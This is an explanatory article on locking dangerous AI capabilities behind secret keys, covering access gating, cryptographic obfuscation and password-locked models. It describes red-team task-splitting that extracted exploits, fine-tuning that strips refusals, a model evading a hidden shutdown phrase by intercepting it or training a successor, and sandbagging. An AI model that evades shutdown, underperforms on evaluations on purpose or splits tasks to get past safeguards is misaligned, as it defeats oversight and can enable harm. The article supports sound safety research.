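# Locking dangerous model capabilities behind a secret trigger

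## What it means to lock a capability

A capability lock is a change to an AI model that makes one of its abilities unusable without a secret key, while people who have the key can use all of the model's abilities. Work on such locks draws on cryptography and machine learning. Knowledge that helps a biologist design a vaccine, or a security engineer find a flaw before criminals do, can also help someone do serious harm. Developers would like to give the biologist and the engineer this help without giving it to everyone else.

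Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, illustrates the difficulty with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who has broken a plan to modify a virus into innocent-looking pieces. A system that judges by wording alone can't tell them apart, so it will turn away some researchers and help some attackers however strict it is. Wybitul proposes that the system also check verified credentials, such as an affiliation confirmed by a research institution. A classifier sorts the model's output into risk categories, and the system releases advanced virology only to users whose credentials match. The proposal is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the largest AI companies now run similar systems.

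### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of an architecture (a fixed plan of arithmetic operations) and weights (the learned numbers those operations use). During training, software adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant. The same adjustments that produce the model's grammar and arithmetic also produce its knowledge of virology, and no label in the weights file marks where that knowledge is stored.

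People use a finished model by prompting it, which means giving it text to respond to and doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than the original training.

A capability is a task the model can do at a stated level when someone prompts it properly or supplies the right key. A model can have a capability without showing it, perhaps because the prompt was poorly written or because training taught the model to decline. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it has, by prompting, fine-tuning or other means. Much of the trouble with locks comes from the difference between the capabilities a model has and the ones it shows.

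### Restricted access on the provider's servers

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they share "identical model weights". They differ in the software around the model. For cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working) and escalates whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the escalated exchange, and the software uses both results to determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead.

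With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts to turn known crashes in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into attacks. The test environment lacked the browser's process sandbox, so this figure does not apply to a browser in ordinary use. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber evaluations Anthropic tried, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on such tasks.

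Only vetted users get the permissive version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes, one for life scientists and one for cybersecurity. The life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and the cybersecurity programme was to include Mythos-class models soon. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had split the preceding model in the same way in June, into Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

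OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first model OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level of its risk framework. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Wider access is to follow through Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of OpenAI's vetting programme. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations.

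The restricted tier has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a dedicated security model on November 5, 2026. The model went first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for offensive testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop. NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland now also have access to OpenAI's cyber models, according to the company's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

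Each of these arrangements is a gate, a check that decides whether an intact capability may be used. Gates can work well against people who can only send requests. Anthropic's contractor Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across many tasks) and got no complete exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split a task into requests that looked defensive or educational, much as in Wybitul's virus example. Four of those sessions produced an exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

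These controls depend on the provider running the model. The account check, the classifiers and the switch to an older model are programs that run alongside it, and a person with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, anyone who stole the weights of the public version would also have the restricted version. A developer who publishes a model's weights also gives up these controls. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes access through closed services as "fundamentally incompatible with open-weight release".

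Developers who keep their models on their own servers avoid that problem, but outside scientists then cannot study the weights, and organisations with sensitive data cannot run the model on their own machines. One company's restraint also does not bind other developers. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. A lock is meant to keep the restriction in place wherever the weights are run.

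### Three requirements

A lock has to meet three requirements. The model must be unable to use the capability without the key. It must do the task as well as if the developer had never locked the capability when a user supplies the key. Locking must also not harm the model's performance on other tasks.

"Inert" needs the most care. A locked capability is inert when having the locked weights makes it no cheaper to obtain than having a comparable model that never learned it. Write $M_L$ for the locked model and $M_0$ for the comparable model. For an adversary $A$ without the key, let $c_A(M)$ be the least it costs, in computing, data and expert labour, to reach the stated level of the capability starting from $M$. The capability is inert against $A$ if

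$$c_A(M_L) \ge c_A(M_0).$$

Unlocking a capability must cost an attacker at least as much as teaching the skill to a model that lacks it. The definition doesn't require the skill to be impossible to obtain, because someone with a good general model, the right scientific papers and enough money can often teach that model the skill, and no lock on a different model prevents this. Suppose that teaching $M_0$ the skill costs a million dollars. A lock meets the definition if undoing it also costs a million, even if somebody pays that, but it fails if an attacker can undo it for two thousand, even if doing so takes some work.

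The comparison also limits how much protection locking can provide. An adversary who finds the locked model too hard to unlock can start from any comparable publicly available model instead. Once $c_A(M_L)$ exceeds $c_A(M_0)$, raising it further adds little protection.

Any two of the requirements are easy to meet together, but meeting all three with one set of weights is hard. A developer who never teaches the model virology gets inertness and unharmed ordinary performance, but the key then has no capability to unlock. Publishing the model with no lock gives everyone, including attackers, complete capability and good ordinary performance. Encrypting the whole model secures inertness and completeness, but the general public can't use the model at all.

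### Three adversaries

Whether a locked capability is inert depends on what an adversary can do. The weakest adversary considered here can only send prompts, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines). This adversary can rephrase a request, add worked examples, split a task into parts and try thousands of times. The provider can watch the attempts and close the account.

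A fine-tuning customer can also change how the model behaves, but only with training data the provider accepts. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that copy without receiving its weights.

The weight-holder has a copy of the weights and can run, inspect and retrain them, but lacks the key. No provider screens a weight-holder's training data or counts their attempts, and nobody can withdraw the copy. A weight-holder can also do everything the other two adversaries can, so a lock that holds against a weight-holder also holds against them, though the reverse is not always true.

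A developer could train two versions of a model that are identical except that only version A is trained on advanced virology. A short program on the developer's server then sends a user's prompts to A if the user enters the right key, a random 128-bit string, and to B otherwise.

This design meets the definition exactly against someone who can only send prompts. Guessing the key at a billion tries a second would take more than $10^{21}$ years on average. Keyholders get all of A. Other users only get answers from B, which is just as good at ordinary work but never learned the capability, so no prompt can elicit it. A fine-tuning customer without the key receives a private copy of B and is no better off.

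A weight-holder has the files and can run the one that contains A directly. The key is still as hard to guess, but that no longer matters because the program that checks it never runs. Obtaining the capability now takes roughly as much effort as loading a file. Packing A, B and the key check into a single file would not help much, since the weight-holder can read the check and remove it.

Moving the check from a separate program into the weights is also not enough. A password-locked model is trained to perform well when a password is in the prompt and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. El Feghali and colleagues report that earlier researchers recovered the abilities of such models, which were still in the weights, by fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations, without the password.

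### Refusals, permissions, encrypted files and watermarks

Several familiar techniques resemble a lock. A refusal is the closest because it is also stored in the weights. Training has taught the model to decline certain requests that it could carry out. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports figures that separate the effect of refusals from that of permissions. It measures how often a model completes requests for advanced work such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on. With Daybreak Blue access, which removes the screening on the server, it completed only 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training the same model further, completed 95.0%.

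In this test, removing the server-side permission changed almost nothing because the trained refusals remained. Further training removed nearly all of them. OpenAI also trained the Cyber model to be better at some security tasks, so the jump does not reflect willingness alone. But much of the skill was already there. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than the Cyber model in the standard setting. Trained refusals like these leave the capability intact, and anyone who has the model's weights can attempt similar retraining.

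A server-side permission does not change the model's weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, use the same underlying model, and a user's account determines which safeguards apply.

Encrypting a stored file of weights gives much stronger protection than either, but it is much less selective, because it withholds every capability, including the harmless ones. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. But the computer that runs the model normally needs the weights in readable form, and once they are decrypted, encryption no longer protects any capability from whoever controls the machine.

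Encryption can still serve as part of a lock. If the developer in the example published version B openly and version A only in encrypted form, a weight-holder without the key would gain nothing from A, and the scheme would meet all three requirements. Cryptographers already have a similar tool, the digital locker, which is a program that holds an encrypted message and returns it only for the right key. But the developer would have to train and store a second complete model, and each keyholder would end up with a readable copy of A that they could leak. Researchers working on locks try to avoid the second model by confining the dangerous part to a small piece of the weights or by making one set of weights behave in two ways.

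Watermarks also use a secret key, but it lets its holder recognise a model's output and doesn't unlock any capability that other users lack. *Theory and AI Alignment*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a scheme he devised at OpenAI. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces some of that randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without its key. The probabilities of the words stay the same, so the quality of the text does not suffer, and someone with the key can later detect a statistical signal that identifies the source. Fable 5.1 also carries a text watermark, which Anthropic added to meet a European code of practice.

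### A secret phrase that switches behaviour off

Aaronson also discusses the reverse of a lock, a hidden failsafe that developers might train into a model. If the model ever began to do terrible harm, someone could give it the instruction "ROSEBUD456" and it would shut itself off. The weights would contain the phrase in cryptographically disguised form, so that even the model, examining its own weights, could not find it in any feasible time. Security researchers call a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input a "backdoor". They usually regard backdoors as an attacker's device, but here the developers would plant one for protection.

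It is an open question whether anyone can build such a thing. Aaronson cites 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who argued that a developer can insert a provably undetectable backdoor into certain classes of machine-learning models, given some standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. He adds that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have since pointed out technical issues with that paper.

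His larger worry, that an undetectable backdoor may still be easy to remove or bypass, also applies to locks. A model that suspected it had a shutdown phrase could, without learning the phrase, wrap itself in code that intercepts anything resembling one, or train a successor without the backdoor. Similarly, even a perfectly hidden key does not protect a locked capability if someone who holds the weights can restore it by retraining.

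Aaronson therefore asks how to define an "unremovable" backdoor, and suggests one that a model can remove only by losing more of its own capabilities than it is willing to. Like inertness, this standard depends on what it takes to defeat the mechanism. For the shutdown phrase, that is how much capability the model would lose by removing the behaviour, while for a lock it is the resources an adversary would need to obtain the capability, compared with starting from a model that never had it.

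## Point functions, digital lockers and program obfuscation

Cryptographers have long worked on a smaller version of this problem: how to build a key check into a program and publish the program's code without giving away the key. The simplest such program computes a point function, which returns 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others. For a key $k$,

$$I_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

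The obvious way to write a point function is to store $k$ in the code as a constant and compare the input with it, but then anyone who opens the file can read the key. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still runs but its code reveals little beyond its behaviour, so obfuscating a point function means hiding $k$.

### Hiding a key behind a hash

The usual method relies on a hash function $H$, which turns an input of any length into a scrambled string of fixed length, say 256 bits. Computing $H$ is fast, but nobody knows a way to get from the output back to the input that beats trying inputs one after another. The developer takes three steps:

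1. Pick a random string $r$, the salt.
2. Compute $h = H(r, k)$.
3. Publish a program that contains $r$ and $h$ but not $k$.

On input $x$, the program computes $H(r, x)$ and returns 1 if the result equals $h$. With 256-bit outputs, any given wrong key has a one in $2^{256}$ chance of producing the same hash. The salt $r$ needn't be secret. It prevents an attacker from using a precomputed table of hashes of common passwords, and it makes two programs with the same key look unrelated.

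Unix computers protect login passwords by storing hashes of them. That practice inspired a proof by Lynn and colleagues, which Canetti and Dakdouk describe in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*. The proof replaces $H$ with a random oracle, an imaginary public function that answers every new input with a fresh random string. Since $h$ is then just the oracle's random answer for $k$, a reader of the code can use it only to test guesses at $k$.

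Nobody can prevent that use, because anyone who has the program can run it. The standard definition of security therefore permits guessing and rules out everything else. An obfuscated program is a "virtual black box" if whatever someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also have worked out by submitting inputs to a sealed machine and reading the answers. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, uses a slightly relaxed version. Let $O(I_k)$ be the obfuscated code for an $n$-bit key. For every efficient adversary $A$ who reads the code and answers a yes-or-no question about $k$, there must be an efficient simulator $S$, which can only submit guesses to the sealed machine, with

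$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(I_k)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{I_k}(1^n) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

The superscript marks what $S$ may query, and the input $1^n$ gives $S$ only the length of the key. The gap $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one over any polynomial in $n$, though a smaller gap may require a larger simulator.

Wee gives an example of an attack the definition permits. An adversary wants to know whether all but the last $3\log_2 n$ bits of the $n$-bit key are zero. Only $n^3$ keys qualify, so the adversary runs the program on each of them, which takes about two million runs for a 128-bit key. The simulator can make the same guesses, so the attack succeeds without violating the definition. Wee observes that in practice, someone who sees an obfuscated password can't do much better than a dictionary attack, which means trying a list of likely passwords.

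### How long guessing takes

A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker can try them all in about 18 minutes and finds the key in about nine on average. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and trying them all at the same speed takes about $10^{22}$ years. A billion such machines would need more than five trillion years on average to find the key.

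The two programs can use the same hash function and rest on the same proof. They differ only in how guessable the key is, and a long key can still be guessable. If a thirty-character passphrase appears on a list of a billion leaked passwords, the attacker finds it within a second. Developers can choose a slow hash, but this slows the attack only by a fixed factor. A hash a million times slower raises the average search time for the 40-bit key from nine minutes to 17 years on one machine, but a thousand machines cut this to about six days.

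Bellare and Stepanovs, in *Point-Function Obfuscation*, treat an unpredictable secret as the minimum condition for any security, because an attacker can guess something like a string of zeros. A short password can be secure on a provider's server because the provider limits the number of attempts. Someone who holds the weights faces no such limit, so a lock on published weights needs a computer-generated random key.

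### What the proofs assume

Real hash functions are fixed public programs, not random oracles. Wee points out that some cryptographic schemes are provably secure with a random oracle but provably insecure when any real function replaces it. Storing a salted hash is still sound engineering, but the proof doesn't strictly apply to it, so cryptographers have looked for constructions that don't need a random oracle.

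Several standard tools do not work. A one-way permutation is a shuffling of strings that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, but it may still expose the first bit of its input. A commitment scheme, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, has to make any two contents look alike, so it cannot serve as a key check, which has to tell the right string from the wrong ones. Wee's construction assumes an unusually strong permutation, for which guessing is close to the best attack. An attacker of size $s$ can reverse it with probability at most $s^c/2^n$ for some constant $c$.

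Wee shows that something like this assumption is unavoidable, without arguing that the assumption is reasonable. An obfuscated point function is a circuit that outputs 1 on exactly one input, the key. If anyone could determine much faster than by exhaustive search whether a given circuit outputs 1 on some input, no obfuscator for point functions could exist.

Much of this difficulty comes from demanding security for keys that are only moderately hard to guess. Bellare and Stepanovs survey the constructions and find few, most of which rely on strong or novel assumptions. But they obtain obfuscators from several standard assumptions when the key is extremely hard to predict, as a sufficiently long random key is. One of these assumptions is learning with errors (LWE), which holds that nobody can efficiently recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations when each equation contains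 a small random error.

### Digital lockers

A point function returns a single bit. To store something behind the key, a program has to return a message $m$:

$$I_{k,m}(x) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } x = k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Canetti and Dakdouk call this kind of obfuscated program a digital locker. Their everyday example is Firefox's password manager, which locks a user's website credentials under one master password.

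With a random oracle, the construction takes one line. The developer splits the hash of $k$ and $r$ into two halves, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and publishes

$$r,\quad R_1(k, r),\quad R_2(k, r) \oplus m.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means flipping each bit of $m$ wherever the other string has a 1. The first half is the check and the second half is a mask. A user who enters $k$ recomputes both halves, sees that the first one matches, and flips the same bits again to recover $m$. To anyone without $k$, the mask looks random, so the masked message does too.

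Canetti and Dakdouk also build a locker without the oracle, using obfuscated point functions. To store the message 101, the program holds four of them. The first contains $k$ and serves as the check. The other three encode the bits in order, with $k$ for each 1 and a random string for the 0. The right key matches the check and the first and third of the remaining functions, which gives 101. A wrong key fails the check.

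The proof was harder than the construction because the program contains many obfuscated copies of the same key, and an obfuscator that is secure when used once may fail when used repeatedly. Canetti and Dakdouk prove this by taking a secure obfuscator and adding to its output a random string of bits and the parity of $k$ at the positions the string marks. One parity bit leaves the obfuscator secure, but each copy gives the attacker another linear equation in the bits of $k$, and roughly $n \log n$ copies are enough to solve for the whole key. The locker therefore needs "composable" point obfuscators, which remain secure when an attacker sees many outputs together. Composable lockers exist if and only if composable point obfuscators do.

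Three further conditions affect anyone who wants to use a locker:

- Under the weaker of the assumptions that Canetti and Dakdouk consider, the message must not depend on the key.
- The definition tolerates a scheme that gives the message away outright for a few particular keys, since a simulator could have tried those keys as well. A random 128-bit key almost never falls among them.
- Bellare and Stepanovs report that if general obfuscation of the kind described below is possible, no locker can be secure against every kind of side information about its key, even where that information leaves the key hard to guess. It is safest to use the key for nothing else.

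A small locker can protect a file of any size, because the developer can encrypt the file with an ordinary cipher and put only the cipher's key, a few dozen bytes, into the locker. Fenteany and Fuller, in *Same Point Composable and Nonmalleable Obfuscated Point Functions*, define lockers as programs that return a stored key to a user who enters the right password. Canetti and Dakdouk extend the design to a list of passwords, each with its own message, so every authorised user can have a different password.

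Fenteany and Fuller study tampering, where someone who can't open a locker may still be able to alter it so that it opens for a related password or returns a changed key. With random oracles, storing a hash of the contents alongside them prevents this. Preventing it without random oracles is difficult. They found a false lemma in one published security proof, and showed that a second tamper-resistant design leaks if a developer locks the same password twice.

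### Opening on the result of a computation

A digital locker opens for one exact string. *Lockable Obfuscation*, by Goyal, Koppula and Waters, makes the condition depend on a program's output instead. The developer supplies a program $P$, a message and a secret lock value $\alpha$. The obfuscated program returns the message on any input $x$ for which $P(x) = \alpha$ and a rejection symbol otherwise. If $P$ returns its input unchanged, the result is a digital locker whose key is $\alpha$.

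Lockable obfuscation hides $P$ as well as the message. If the developer picks $\alpha$ at random and keeps it from the attacker, the attacker can't distinguish the published code from the output of a simulator that knows only the sizes of the program and the message:

$$\mathrm{Obf}(1^\lambda, P, \mathit{msg}, \alpha) \approx_c \mathrm{Sim}(1^\lambda, 1^{|P|}, 1^{|\mathit{msg}|}).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the level of security and $\approx_c$ means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two. The proof assumes that the learning with errors problem is hard. Wichs and Zirdelis independently developed nearly the same notion, and they allow $\alpha$ to come from any distribution that makes it hard enough to guess.

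The main application in the paper is a form of encryption in which each user's key decrypts only the files whose attributes (for an e-mail, perhaps its sender and subject) satisfy a rule. Earlier schemes mostly left the attributes readable. Goyal and colleagues encrypt a random $\alpha$ under the attributes, let $P$ be the program that tries to decrypt it with the user's key, and lock the real message with $\alpha$ as the lock value. A user with a suitable key recovers $\alpha$ and receives the message. Anyone else learns neither the message nor the attributes.

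The condition on $\alpha$ limits what such a lock can test. For example, the security guarantee doesn't cover a lock that opens whenever a program judges the user to be a legitimate biologist, because the program's output is "yes" or "no" and anyone can guess "yes". The computation has to involve a secret that the attacker lacks, such as the private key of an institution that vouches for its staff.

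### Gates and lockers

Consider a short program for network engineers. One subroutine, `scan`, lists the machines on a network, and anyone may use it. Another, `takeover`, seizes control of those machines, and only holders of a random 128-bit key should be able to run it. The developer could protect `takeover` with a gate:

```
if H(salt, x) == stored_hash:
    takeover(network)
else:
    scan(network)
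```

Or the developer could put it in a locker:

```
if H(salt, x) == stored_hash:
    code = decrypt(ciphertext, x)
    run(code, network)
else:
    scan(network)
```

To a user who can only type in keys, the two programs behave identically, and both hide the key equally well.

A person who has the gated program's code can run `takeover` without the key, because the subroutine's instructions are in the file. They can delete the check on the first line or call the subroutine directly. Either takes a few minutes, whether the key has 40 bits or 128. The obfuscated point function still keeps $k$ secret, but its security guarantee doesn't cover the code after the check.

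Deleting the check from the second program doesn't help, because the code after it is encrypted. Someone with the file knows roughly how long the subroutine is and perhaps, from the documentation, what it does. To get a working copy, they must guess the key or write `takeover` themselves, which they could have done without the file. The locked subroutine is therefore inert in the sense defined earlier, while the gated one is not, however long its key is.

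Like any encrypted file, the locker doesn't prevent a keyholder from leaking its contents. The developer must also be able to separate the dangerous part from the rest, which is easy if it is a self-contained subroutine. But if `takeover` consisted mostly of calls to the code that `scan` uses, encrypting the remaining code would protect little.

Both designs recur in work on language models. Some researchers have built point functions out of artificial neurons, so the check is part of the network. Others have stored a skill in a small encrypted add-on to the weights, which acts as a digital locker. A useful test of any such proposal is what remains in the file after somebody deletes the check.

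### Obfuscating the whole program

A developer who can't separate the dangerous part of a model might instead scramble the entire program so that nobody can find or remove the check for the secret trigger. Companies have for years sold products based on a similar principle, called white-box cryptography, which tries to hide a secret key inside running code in payment and copy-protection systems. In *5Gen-C*, Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova report that attackers had broken all of these schemes, and argue for constructions with a rigorous cryptographic foundation.

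In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. They constructed programs whose code, however scrambled, reveals information that someone who can only run the programs cannot learn.

In outline, the proof uses two small programs that share secret random strings $a$ and $b$. The first, $C$, returns $b$ on input $a$ and 0 on everything else, so it is a point function with a message. The second, $D$, takes another program as input, runs it on $a$, and returns 1 if the result is $b$ and 0 otherwise. Someone who has the code of both can run $D$ on $C$ and get 1. If $C$ were replaced by a program that always returns 0, they would get 0, so they can tell which of the two programs they have. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because scrambled code still runs. Someone who can only submit inputs has no code of $C$ to give to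 $D$ and has practically no chance of guessing $a$, so they can't tell $C$ from the program that always returns 0.

These programs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't mean that every program is impossible to obfuscate. Wee notes that researchers could still study restricted classes of programs, such as point functions, or use weaker definitions of security.

Barak and his colleagues also proposed the most important weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). As Hsieh (2025) states it for circuits, iO requires that if $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and $C_0(x) = C_1(x)$ for every input $x$, no efficient adversary can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This doesn't directly guarantee that anything stays hidden, so it looks too weak to be useful.

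iO is nevertheless enough to protect the gate in the network program. Suppose the gate uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, a public function that stretches a random 128-bit key into 256 bits that look random. The program stores $t = G(k)$ and opens when $G(x) = t$. If we replace $t$ with a truly random 256-bit string, nobody without $k$ can notice the change, because the outputs of $G$ look random. But $G$ has at most $2^{128}$ outputs among $2^{256}$ possible strings, so the new string is almost certainly not one of them and no input opens the gate. The altered program therefore behaves exactly like one that never contained `takeover`, padded to the same length. By the definition of iO, the obfuscated versions of these two programs are indistinguishable.

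Together, these steps mean that a person without the key can't tell the obfuscated gated program from an obfuscated program that only ever had `scan`. The gate would then be as strong as a locker, and the developer wouldn't have to separate the dangerous code from the rest. Goyal and colleagues describe earlier iO constructions that end in the same kind of test.

### From candidates to foundations

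For twelve years, nobody had a plausible way to build iO, until Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. It used multilinear maps, which let anyone add and multiply numbers and test whether the result is zero, all without seeing the numbers. The original security argument was heuristic, and Goyal and colleagues cite 13 papers as examples of the steady stream of attacks on the candidate maps.

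*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, surveys the field and presents their own construction, which avoids this weakness. They derive its security from conjectures about hard problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Since then, the main obstacle to using iO has been the amount of computation it requires.

### What general obfuscation costs

Apon, Huang and colleagues, in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, built the first working obfuscator of this kind in 2014. Their software turns a logical formula into a sequence of pairs of matrices. To evaluate the program, a user picks one matrix from each pair according to a bit of the input and multiplies them in order, and one entry of the product gives the answer. The software multiplies neighbouring matrices by random ones that cancel only in the right order, then encodes every entry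 with a multilinear map. Apon and colleagues tested it on point functions, using 32 processor cores:

| Key length | Time to obfuscate | Size of the result | Time to check one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17 minutes | 1.75 GB | 58 seconds |
| 12 bits | 81 minutes | 9.07 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| 16 bits | 6.5 hours | 31.13 GB | 11 minutes |

The paper's conclusion gives slower times for the 16-bit case, about 9 hours and 3.3 hours. Those figures probably predate improvements the team adopted from outside researchers.

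In *Point Obviouscation*, Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues (2014) broke the team's public challenge, a 25 GB obfuscated 14-bit point function with a nominal 60 bits of security. They tried possible keys instead of attacking the cryptography, so security was again limited by how easily the key could be guessed. A 14-bit key has only 16,384 possible values, but the original program took 245 minutes to test each one, so testing them all on one PC would have taken 7.6 years. Bernstein and colleagues rewrote the program to take under five minutes per input and found the key in 23 hours on 20 PCs. Further work cut the time to 19 minutes on 21 PCs.

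Apon and colleagues acknowledge that publishing an ordinary SHA hash, which takes up a few dozen bytes, hides a point function far more efficiently than their general method. They used the general method because it works in principle for any program, and the point function was the most interesting one they could obfuscate in a reasonable time.

Three years later, Halevi, Halevi and colleagues implemented a different scheme in *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (2017). To keep it feasible, they left out a safeguard against inputs that mix incompatible bits, which restricted them to programs that read each input bit only once. Even so, they didn't expect any implementation of the schemes then available to handle much larger cases.

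A more recent article in the newsletter zeroknowledge, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, reports that obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file. That is worse than the 8-bit result of 2014, but the comparison is a poor measure of progress because the earlier software relied on multilinear maps of the kind that cryptanalysts later attacked.

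The most ambitious current effort is by Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation. In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park write that iO "remains far from practical". Their method replaces one very inefficient step with plain matrix products, which they estimate makes that step at least $2^{118}$ times faster. They calculated this speedup rather than measuring it, and it mainly reflects how slow the old step was. Decryption now accounts for nearly all of the estimated running time. The security argument relies on a new assumption related to learning with errors and on an idealised model similar to a random oracle.

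PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits as a goal and overall completion as 10%. Sixty-four bits hold eight characters of text, which is shorter than almost any prompt to a language model.

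## Passwords trained into a model's behaviour

No obfuscator can yet handle a program the size of a language model, but a developer can train the model itself to check for a password. Ordinary fine-tuning can teach the model to answer well when the prompt contains a secret phrase and poorly when it doesn't. Someone who has the weights can't remove the check by deleting a line of code, because it is in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

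*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models of this kind to study how evaluators might miss dangerous abilities, rather than as a safeguard. A developer might train a model to look harmless during tests, or a misaligned model might underperform of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. Few natural cases are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones. Because they knew which ability each model was hiding, they could measure how much of it an evaluator could recover without the password. Any recovery method that works for an evaluator could also be used to bypass a password meant to keep the ability locked.

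### How a model learns a password

The recipe requires a strong policy and a weak policy, meaning two ways of answering prompts. Each policy is usually another model. For competition mathematics, the strong policy was Deepseek-7B-Math, which has seven billion weights, and the weak policy was a fine-tuned version of the smaller Pythia-1B. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Pythia to imitate the strong model's answers because otherwise it often didn't attempt the problem.

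They then built the locked model in four steps:

1. Choose a collection of problems, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{lock}}$, on which the model should hide its ability.
2. Pair each problem, without the password, with an answer from the weak policy.
3. Put the password before and after the problem and pair the result with an answer from the strong policy.
4. Fine-tune the strong base model on both sets of pairs.

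The training set that Greenblatt and colleagues define is the union $W \cup S$ of the weak pairs and the strong pairs:

$$W = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}, \qquad S = \{(p + x + p,\ y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem from $\mathcal{D}_{\text{lock}}$, $y$ an answer, $p$ the password, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ the two policies, and the plus sign joins pieces of text. Both halves contain the same kind of problem, so the password is the model's only cue for which policy to imitate.

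The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A model trained only on prompts with and without this sentence might learn to treat any odd sentence as the password. So Greenblatt and colleagues put wrong passwords into 80% of the weak examples, including chess openings, remarks about swordfish and random identifiers.

The training worked as intended. On MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, the locked model solved about 45% with the password and about 3% without it.

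### Prompts and guessed passwords

Greenblatt and colleagues first tested how much of the locked capabilities prompts alone could recover. Adding worked examples with correct answers to the prompt didn't raise the locked models' scores. They had trained the multiple-choice model to ignore such examples, but the examples also failed on the mathematics model, which had no such training. They also tried simple jailbreaks and guesses at the password, but only prompts with elements very close to the real password helped.

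A model trained to respond to a password can also partly respond to a near miss, which matters for a lock because a program that compares hashes would reject a guess that is wrong by one letter. Greenblatt and colleagues warn against reading much into the resistance they saw, because they made no special effort to defend the models against jailbreaks and consider the models a poor test of prompting attacks.

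### Recovering the ability from a few good answers

Fine-tuning was far more effective. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on correct answers to problems left out of the locking data, then tested them on other problems, never using the password. Most of the correct answers came from GPT-4 or the benchmarks, since an evaluator wouldn't have access to the strong policy.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Base of the weak policy | Good answers needed to recover most of the ability |
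|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A few, with a lasting gap |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

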